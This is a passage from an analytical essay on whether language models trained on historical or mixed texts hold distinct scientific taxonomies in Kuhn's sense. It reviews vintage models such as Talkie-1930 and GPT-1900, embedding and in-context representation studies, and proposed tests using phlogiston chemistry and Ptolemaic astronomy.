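Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they know of. It learned from English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on texts from 1700 to 1913. They also mention the History LLMs, or Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians built with several cutoff dates.

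A developer who publishes as mhla made GPT-1900 and a sister model with a slightly later cutoff. According to the page *GPT-1905*, the sister model has information about Max Planck's early work but not about special relativity or the photon. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents a model for classical Chinese.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
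| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| History LLMs | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion tokens | 1905 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |

A cutoff is useful only if it falls before the revolution we want to study. All the English models learned mostly from books written long after Copernicus, so their kind *planet* should be close to ours. "Ether" is a better test word for GPT-1900 and GPT-1905, because most physicists then thought light was a wave in a medium called the ether. Talkie's texts continue for 25 years after Einstein dropped the ether, so they include both views.

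*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) has the closest match, for planets, to the imaginary older astronomy model. Its models learned from astronomy written before Copernicus, with explicit references to a sun-centred system filtered out. The study tests whether such models can produce ideas close to the missing theory, but not whether they group the sun with Mars.

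### How surprising is the future?

Most tests of vintage models measure how improbable a model finds a piece of text. If the model gives the text a probability p, then

bits per byte = −log₂ p / (length of the text in bytes)

An English letter normally takes up one byte. If a model gives a ten-letter word a probability of 1/1,024, encoding the word takes 10 bits, or 1 bit per byte. At a probability of 1/32,768, it takes 15 bits, or 1.5 bits per byte. A higher value means the model predicted the text less well.

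Luo and colleagues took descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and calculated the average bits per byte before and after each model's cutoff. These are some of the results, where a base model is one without further training as a chatbot:

| Model | Before its cutoff | After its cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 base | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900 base | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
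| TypewriterLM base | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama, a modern chatbot with a 2023 cutoff, has a ratio as high as Talkie's. Its figure is uncertain because only 38 events on the list fall after 2023, but a high ratio is unsurprising, since any model should predict news from after its training less well. We therefore can't conclude from Talkie's ratio that its categories conflict with ours, any more than we could conclude from Llama's that its categories conflict with those of people in 2024.

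The curves over time are more informative. Llama's bits per byte stay fairly flat from decade to decade and fall slightly for recent events, while the vintage models' values rise around their cutoffs. This is good evidence that the cutoffs had an effect. But a model may have high bits per byte on an event just because its training texts don't mention the people and places involved.

Liu improves on the simple ratio by dividing a model's bits per character by a modern model's on the same passages, which corrects for passages that are hard for all models. The passages come from court annals, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that cover the years 1645 to 1911. Lüshi-1840 needed 0.96 times as many bits as the modern model for events up to 1820, and 1.33 times as many for events after 1840. The ratio of the later figure to the earlier one is 1.38, compared with about 1.00 for four other modern models.

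Even this corrected ratio needs careful interpretation, because a small model trained on a collection that included those annals scored 1.09. Liu therefore trained smaller models that differed only in their training texts. Adding later court records lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' curves separated in the 1820s, when the added records begin. Liu concludes that the test reflects which sources a model learned from and can't establish a single cutoff year. The test seems even less able to establish a difference in categories.

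Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, tests vocabulary more directly by using words instead of events. He trained Polish models on texts from 1800 to 1918 and compared words from the period with later words in matching sentences. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap, and their loss on the period words was higher than the vintage model's. So the vintage model does have a different vocabulary, but much of the difference could simply be missing words, such as "television".

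Luo and colleagues also asked TypewriterLM what nine words meant. It described a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle and "matches" as the act of matching, but a train as a row of cars behind a locomotive. It defined a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive". They call this a preliminary exploration because another prompt might bring out another sense. Old senses like these are also easy to add to a modern vocabulary, since calling both a carriage and a bus a coach doesn't conflict with what we expect of either.

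### GPT-1900 and the quantum

The tests on GPT-1900 use a better case, because later evidence contradicted what physicists in 1900 expected of light. Classical theory predicted far too much short-wavelength light in black-body radiation, the light that a hot, perfectly absorbing body gives off. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim blue light can do this in some metals when bright red light can't, which is odd if light is a continuous wave. Planck and Einstein explained these results by supposing that energy comes in fixed amounts, or quanta.

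*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a version of GPT-1900 that mhla trained to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for such observations. After its original training, the model was trained on physics texts, then on example answers about physics, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

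The model scored 0.58 on the physics evaluation, and mhla says that a later version did better. The page does not explain how the answers were scored. The result could mean that the model often proposed quanta, or only that it often said something sensible about why the old theory failed. It is also the highest score the model reached during the run, so it may slightly overstate the model's ability. As mhla cautions, we should expect this version to do well only on physics questions.

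The further training is a more serious difficulty. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which mhla calls the foundation for the physics reasoning models, had been trained on physics texts from before 1905, not just from before 1900. Planck proposed his quanta in 1900, so some of those texts may have contained the answer to the black-body problem. On the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, mhla acknowledges that the standard base model's data included some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter series of models that starts from a base model with only pre-1900 text and uses filtered physics texts.

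Even without any leaks, we would learn little about the model's kinds from a good score. The questions present evidence against the old physics, and the training rewards explaining why the old physics fails. Suppose the model answers that light delivers its energy in packets. It may have moved light out of the kind *wave*, which nineteenth-century physicists took to exclude particles. Or it may still treat light as a wave in the ether and explain the packets by saying that the metal can absorb energy only in lumps, which would leave the old kinds unchanged. Whether or not the model could have discovered quantum theory, we could find out which kinds it applies by asking it whether light still needs a medium and whether two beams can still cancel each other out.

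### Leaks, bad scans and modern teachers

Other vintage models were also trained on some text from after their cutoffs. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the present one has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The library catalogue had dated every volume to 1882, the year the series began. Liu's first attempt at a collection assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. The repaired collection still includes at least four books written after 1840.

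In Luo's tests, the vintage models gave some correct information about fewer than 1% of the later events, so the leaks are probably small. A few modern pages should hardly change what a model learns about words like "light", which is common in old books, but they could determine almost everything it learns about words like "quantum".

Poor scans have a much larger effect. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old texts in two versions, one transcribed by people and one by conventional scanning software. For the same amount of computation, models trained on the scanned version reached 30% of the performance of those trained on the human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple automatic cleaning. A modern model trained on web pages doesn't have this problem. If it represents a rare word such as "phlogiston" differently from a model trained on old texts, the reason may be that the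 scanning software misread the word half the time.

The models are also weak by modern standards. On a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gets about a quarter right, GPT-1900 scored 37%, TypewriterLM 43% and Talkie 56%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77%. So when a vintage model gives a strange answer about physics, the most likely explanation is often that the model is weak. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875 described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, interpret as a sign of how Victorians organised the world. But a version of this model answered none of Luo's questions about events before 1875 fully correctly, and a model that weak could produce odd comparisons about anything.

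Some of the weakness comes from how the test questions are written. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in old-fashioned prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A fair comparison therefore has to balance the style of the questions as well as their subject.

Turning a vintage model into a chatbot brings in another modern influence. Talkie's makers took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used the modern model Claude to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They report that after this training, an earlier version was "speaking in listicles". Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". This is stricter, but Claude still wrote the instructions for the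 first thousand examples.

Researchers can avoid this influence by testing base models and comparing the probabilities they assign to ready-made answers. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, suggests that results depend heavily on the scoring method. Talkie led when the test compared probabilities but was not especially strong when it had to write its own answers, and recent modern models scored above 90% on knowledge and fill-in-the-blank questions. A modern model's ability to give a period answer doesn't settle how it sorts things, since a historian can also give such an answer while sorting things in a modern way.

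### The comparison nobody has made

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a vintage and a modern language model's internal geometry on scientific kind terms such as "ether", "atom" or "planet". The nearest result is Grigorian and Yaghoobian's finding that the association between "time" and "factory" was 2.1 times stronger in their Victorian model than in a modern one. They call this "computational proof" of a change in how people thought of time, which is too strong. If most word pairs have higher similarities in the Victorian model, a ratio above 1 for this pair may not reflect any change specific to "time" and "factory". Even a real difference might only show that Victorians wrote more about factory hours.

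Other studies have done parts of the comparison we need. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026) trained separate word embeddings on older and newer writing, aligned the two spaces, and located new words among the old ones. *DHPLT* (2026) aligns embeddings from different years using a standard method for fitting one set of points onto another, but its earliest texts date from 2011. *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization* (2026) looks for geometric signs of scientific revolutions and finds similar ones in several embedding models. But the models it names are all modern, so agreement between them can't show how a model without the later science would arrange the same terms.

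An economic history paper, *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), uses a model trained on historical English on the grounds that modern models would place "phlogiston" and "ether" far from other scientific terms. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

talkie-lm has released a suitable pair of models, Talkie and *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same design but was trained on 260 billion tokens of modern web text. Researchers could run both models on the same sentences and average each word's activation vectors within each model. They would fit a translation map, preferably a rotation, between the two sets of vectors using everyday words such as "bread", "river" and "Tuesday", and test it on other everyday words to find the normal error. They would then measure the error on the disputed kind terms. The sentences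 would have to make each term's sense clear, because on the modern web "ether" can also mean an anaesthetic or a cryptocurrency.

The disputed terms should be compared with words that are equally rare in each model's texts. Suppose we measure error as one minus the cosine between the translated vector and the modern one, and "ether" has an error of 0.45. If everyday words have an average error of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, "ether" is five standard deviations above their average. But if equally rare words have an average error of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.10, "ether" is half a standard deviation above theirs, and we have shown only that rare words translate badly.

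"Planet" would be a useful control because both models should have the modern kind. A large error on it would suggest that the map's errors reflect something other than a scientific revolution. If "ether" had a large error and "planet" didn't, researchers could check whether neighbouring terms such as "light" and "vacuum" also had large errors, and then try teaching the vintage model the modern kinds, as in the earlier test with "sun-circler".

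The twins' training texts also differ in more than period. According to talkie-lm, the two sets cover significantly different subjects, and only one consists of scans. A series of models with different cutoffs, built in the same way from the same kinds of source, would allow a better comparison. The History LLMs may come close to this, since their cutoffs fall on both sides of the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. The later models presumably also learned from the older texts, which would make any difference smaller. But if the error on "electron" jumped when the added years included the 1920s, and the error on "planet" did not, it would be hard to attribute the jump to the scans or the choice of subjects.

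## Does a model trained on rival theories hold one scheme or many?

A vintage model learns mainly from one side of a scientific revolution, but a general language model learns from both. Its training text probably includes Ptolemy and Copernicus, as well as the eighteenth-century chemists Joseph Priestley, who named a gas "dephlogisticated air", and Antoine Lavoisier, who named the same gas oxygen. It certainly includes many modern pages about all four. If Kuhn is right, no single taxonomy can contain both sides' kinds, so it is unclear what the model does with them.

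### Merging, switching or keeping a glossary

The two chemists also disagreed about which substances were compounds. In phlogiston theory, a metal was a compound of phlogiston and its calx, the simpler, powdery substance that remained after heating. Lavoisier held that the metal was the simple substance and that the calx was a compound of the metal and oxygen.

A model might merge the two systems into one taxonomy and apply it to texts of every period. It would then have to blur the kinds that conflict, perhaps by treating metals and calces as about equally simple. A prompt in Priestley's style would change its vocabulary but not its inferences.

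A model trained on rival theories might switch between several taxonomies depending on the surrounding text. If so, it would infer that a newly discovered metal is a compound after some pages of Priestley, and that the same metal is an element after some pages of Lavoisier, even though no old book mentions that metal.

Or the model might have one modern taxonomy and a glossary of how people once used words. It could explain that "dephlogisticated air" is what we call oxygen, and repeat what Priestley wrote about it. But on a question that the old books don't answer, it would tend to fall back on modern chemistry. It wouldn't slip the other way, because nothing would lead it to bring phlogiston into a modern conversation. This arrangement is quite plausible, since modern authors probably wrote most of the training text about phlogiston, and they usually explain it as a mistake.

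Kuhn's historian also has a modern taxonomy, which he keeps separate from the old one. He has more than a glossary, because he can use the old kinds to form expectations. Kuhn's own first reading of Aristotle, which was Newtonian, is closer to the glossary. A model could resemble the later Kuhn if it used modern kinds by default and used others properly when the context called for them. It would still give modern answers to ordinary questions, so we can't tell from those answers whether a model switches taxonomies or has a glossary. We need to see how it handles unfamiliar cases in an old context.

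### One word with several senses

A model can switch between schemes only if context can change how it represents a word, and historians of science have good evidence that context does this. Simons (2024), in *Meaning at the Planck scale?*, studied the word "Planck", which in physics papers can refer to a space telescope, a system of units, an equation or the physicist Max Planck. He labelled 2,900 uses by hand and extracted an embedding for each from five versions of the language model BERT. He then averaged the embeddings for each sense and checked whether each use was closest to the average for its own sense.

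The three versions trained on physics or astronomy papers scored above 0.98 out of 1. The general-purpose version scored about 0.96 with two senses and 0.92 with six. These scores may be slightly inflated because each average included the uses it then helped to classify, and because about half of the labelled uses referred to the telescope.

Simons also used an algorithm to sort more than 300,000 unlabelled uses into five clusters. In the clearest result, references to the telescope overtook references to the units in 2012–13, around the time the telescope's operators released their first map of the whole sky. References to the telescope later settled at about twice the frequency of references to the units.

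The study opens with Kuhn's remark that the Copernicans changed the meaning of "planet", but the senses of "Planck" are not rivals in that way. The word can refer to a telescope or to a set of units, and one taxonomy can include both. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can separate the senses of a word, but it provides no evidence about how a model handles rival senses.

The word "virtual" comes a little closer, because its main use in physics developed along with a theory. In *Expanding conceptual histories*, Zichert, Simons and Wüthrich (2025) collected 126,540 uses of it from the *Physical Review* journals between 1924 and 2022, and trained BERT further on the articles. They averaged the word's embeddings for each year and measured how far the average moved from the year before. It moved a lot until about 1950, when physicists were adopting Feynman diagrams and "virtual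 photon" was becoming a standard phrase. After that it moved much less, but the embeddings within each year spread out, which suggests that physicists were using the word in more and more ways.

Only 384 of the articles date from before 1950. An average of a few uses will vary from year to year even if nobody changes what they mean, so the early instability is probably overstated. Zichert and colleagues found statistically significant shifts between almost all pairs of years, but this doesn't establish that the early shifts were larger than the later ones.

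The study also used a single model for the whole century. The researchers decided against training a separate version for each period because they assumed that the context would already fit each use to its time, which comes close to assuming that the model switches. Two of them, Zichert and Simons, have since become more cautious. Their 2026 survey of the field, *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, warns that most current language models "risk projecting contemporary meanings into earlier texts" and mentions further training on dated texts as a remedy. They don't measure the size of the effect, but if they are right, a model's embedding of "virtual" in a 1930 paper may be too close to its modern sense, and researchers would then underestimate how much the word had changed.

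### Can a prompt rearrange familiar words?

If a model switches between taxonomies, a prompt should be able to change which things the model groups together. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*; not the group that studied nested kinds in Gemma) tested a similar effect with invented arrangements of words. They placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on an imaginary four-by-four grid. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B a long list of these words, produced by moving randomly from neighbour to neighbour on the grid, and tested whether it could predict a word that might come next.

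The predictions improved as the list grew. The researchers plotted the model's average vectors for the sixteen words along the two directions in which they varied most, and the points came to form a grid. When they arranged words in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one.

The days of the week are a better parallel to rival theories, because the model has already learned an order for them. When the list followed a scrambled order, the usual ring of days stayed in the two directions of greatest variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still predicted the scrambled order well. So it can follow the prompt's order without losing the one from its training, somewhat as Kuhn's historian does. However, two orders of the same days don't conflict as two taxonomies do,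 since we can list the days by date or alphabetically without changing any of our beliefs.

The grid also has a simpler explanation. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 post by Arditi, points out that a model can do well at this task by copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, "bird" is a correct answer the next time "apple" comes up. Language models are known to copy like this using attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some of these heads look up what followed a word last time, and others carry information from each word to the next.

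When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest look-up heads, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the points still formed a grid. When he switched off the 32 heads that best carried information to the following word, accuracy fell to about 0.30 and the grid broke up. Switching off 32 other random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

Carrying information forward can produce the grid because each word in the list comes just after one of its neighbours. Suppose three words lie in a row and start with the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that every pair has a cosine of 0. If we add to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, we get (1, 1, 0), (½, 1, ½) and (0, 1, 1). The cosine is now 0.87 between neighbours and 0.5 between the two ends. The similarities between the vectors now reflect the order of the row, although the calculation only used pairs of neighbours.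 Arditi got a clear grid from sixteen random vectors in the same way. He admits that this doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many words, since the heads are active from the start.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave the same model text that alternated between a grid and a ring made of the same sixteen words. When half the text came from each, both shapes were visible in the model's activations, in perpendicular directions. They say copying alone would have produced a single blend. They also calculated the average difference between the model's activations on grid text and on ring text, and added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model read ring text. This moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the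 same length had almost no effect.

Some of their other results are less convincing. One score should fall as neighbouring words move closer together, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, so it doesn't support their claim that the model's geometry came to mirror the ring. In another test, they replaced an activation from a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt. The model then favoured some pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt. But those pairs may have been adjacent in the grid prompt, in which case the new activation could have carried over an answer copied from that prompt.

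For Kuhn's purposes, it matters more whether the model can use the new arrangement to answer new questions. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of rearrangement in four other models. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked them to apply it to another word. The models got at best about 40% right on the small grid. When the researchers listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75% right, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The researchers conclude that the new representations are largely "inert", meaning they are present but have little effect on later tasks.

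GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason not to infer a change of taxonomy from a change of geometry, because Kuhn's kinds have to support expectations about new cases. The results are weaker evidence about Ptolemy's or Priestley's kinds, because a model learns those from books during training, not from a list of words in a prompt.

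### Reconstructing a thesaurus from 1911

If a model has a dominant modern taxonomy, it should have trouble reproducing an old one. Roget's *Thesaurus* is a convenient test because it sorts English words under a thousand numbered headings. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) drew 30 headings at random from the 1911 edition and asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to reconstruct the words listed under each.

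The model stayed on topic for every heading but one, but only about a third of the nouns it gave appear under the same heading in the 1911 edition, and the share was lower for verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The 1911 edition marks obsolete words with a dagger. The model produced none of the 262 marked words, compared with 269 of the 2,496 unmarked ones (10.8%). At that rate, it would have produced about 28 of the marked words.

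The model also tended to list words that are common today. On the scale Boudourides used, the typical word the model recovered is about 1.6 times as common in present-day English as the typical word it missed. The words it added were about as common as those it recovered.

The model went wrong on one heading, "Dextrality". In 1911 this heading covered right-handedness and the right-hand side, with words such as "dexter" and "starboard". The model gave "dexterity", "deftness" and "nimble", which relate to skill, and none of its words were on the 1911 list. For "Brown", seven of its twelve words were on the 1911 list for that heading.

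The missing obsolete words are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were already obsolete in 1911 and someone writing down the ordinary vocabulary of that year might have left them out too. The prompt also asked for only 10 to 20 words in each list, which would favour common words. Words that were common in 1911 and have since gone out of use would be more informative. "Dextrality" is a better example of a modern sense displacing an old one, but it is only one of thirty headings.

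The test also depends on memory of a particular book. A historian can read Edwardian English well without being able to recite Roget's thesaurus, and the model might have done just as badly with a thesaurus from last year. Boudourides suggests that the model drifts towards the present-day usage in its training text, but says that his experiment doesn't test this explanation. The results fit a model that has a modern vocabulary and an incomplete glossary of older terms, but they don't rule out one that could use older kinds if given pages of period text.

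### One concept space for many languages?

Models also learn from many human languages, and researchers know more about how models combine these. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 models to complete text in other languages, for instance by translating a French word into Chinese. They then decoded the models' middle layers as if they were the output. In these layers, the English word for the right answer was often more probable than the word in the target language, which overtook it only near the final layer. The researchers conclude that the middle layers use a concept space closer to English than to other languages, probably because most of the training text was English.

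Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same concepts in different languages. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave synonyms in each language.

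This is good evidence that a model can share concepts across languages. But it concerns words like "small", which are easy to translate, so the model had no conflicting kinds to merge. A better test would use words that divide things differently, such as the French words for floor coverings, none of which matches "mat". If a model sorted descriptions of floor coverings by the English boundaries even when writing in French, it would be relying on English the way a model with a glossary relies on modern chemistry.

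### Many speakers and no scheme

Some philosophers would reject the choice between one scheme and many. On a role-play account, a language model has no beliefs or categories of its own, but it can produce the speech of characters who have them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) defend a view like this in *Role Play with Large Language Models*. They imagine a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object. A person would have settled on one object, but the model never committed to one. If it generates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

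On this view, a model that writes as Priestley is like an actor, and the taxonomy it uses belongs to the role. The modern chatbot that answers ordinary questions is another role. This helps explain why it is hard to say which of a model's sentences are sincere. Kuhn's historian can also speak as a Ptolemaic astronomer, but he has a language of his own to return to, and on this view the model does not.

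The role-play account is persuasive about whose scheme it is, but it leaves open how well the model plays the role. An actor who has only memorised Priestley's lines can't answer questions outside the script, but one who has learned the chemistry can. If a model playing Priestley consistently sorted unfamiliar substances as he would have, something in its weights would have to support that, and the model would meet Kuhn's conditions while it played the part. It would then matter less whether we said the model has the taxonomy or only that it can produce a character who does.

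### Keeping to one chemistry

To test this, researchers could give a model several pages by phlogiston chemists, without modern commentary, and then ask about an invented metal, veltium, so that the model can't have read the answers. They could ask whether veltium is simple or compound, and what happens when a chemist heats its calx with charcoal and gets the metal back. A phlogiston chemist would say that the charcoal adds something to the calx, while Lavoisier would say that it removes something from it.

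They could then ask fifty questions, some about veltium and some that the old books answer directly, and count the modern inferences. They could ask the same questions in another conversation that begins with pages of Lavoisier. A model that had merged the two chemistries would make similar inferences in both conversations, while one that switched between them would make different inferences in each. A model with a glossary would do well on questions from the old books but slip into modern chemistry when asked about veltium. If the slips came only late in the conversation, the model might just be losing track of the opening pages, in which case repeating them should help.

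A model might give the right answers in either conversation for the wrong reasons, so researchers should also intervene on its activations, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues did. "Planet" is a good word for this. They would look for one direction that separates planets from other bodies when the model reads modern astronomy, and another that does so when it reads Ptolemaic astronomy. An edit to the activations lasts only while the model is processing a particular text, so they would have to remove each direction in the other context:

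| Arrangement | Remove the modern direction in a Ptolemaic context | Remove the Ptolemaic direction in a modern context |
|---|---|---|
| One merged taxonomy | Answers change | Answers change |
| Several taxonomies | Little change | Little change |
| Modern taxonomy with a glossary | Answers change | Little change |

If the model uses a glossary, the effect should be one-sided, because the model would work out the Ptolemaic answers from the modern kind, perhaps by starting with the modern planets, adding the sun and moon, and leaving out the earth. The questions should mainly be about those three bodies, because facts about Mars, which is a planet in both systems, could make the two contexts look connected even in a model that switches between schemes.

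Each removal would also have to change the answers in its own context. Otherwise "little change" might only mean that the researchers had removed the wrong direction. Even a clear result in favour of several taxonomies would not rule out the role-play account, since a model that improvised both astronomers well would give the same result.
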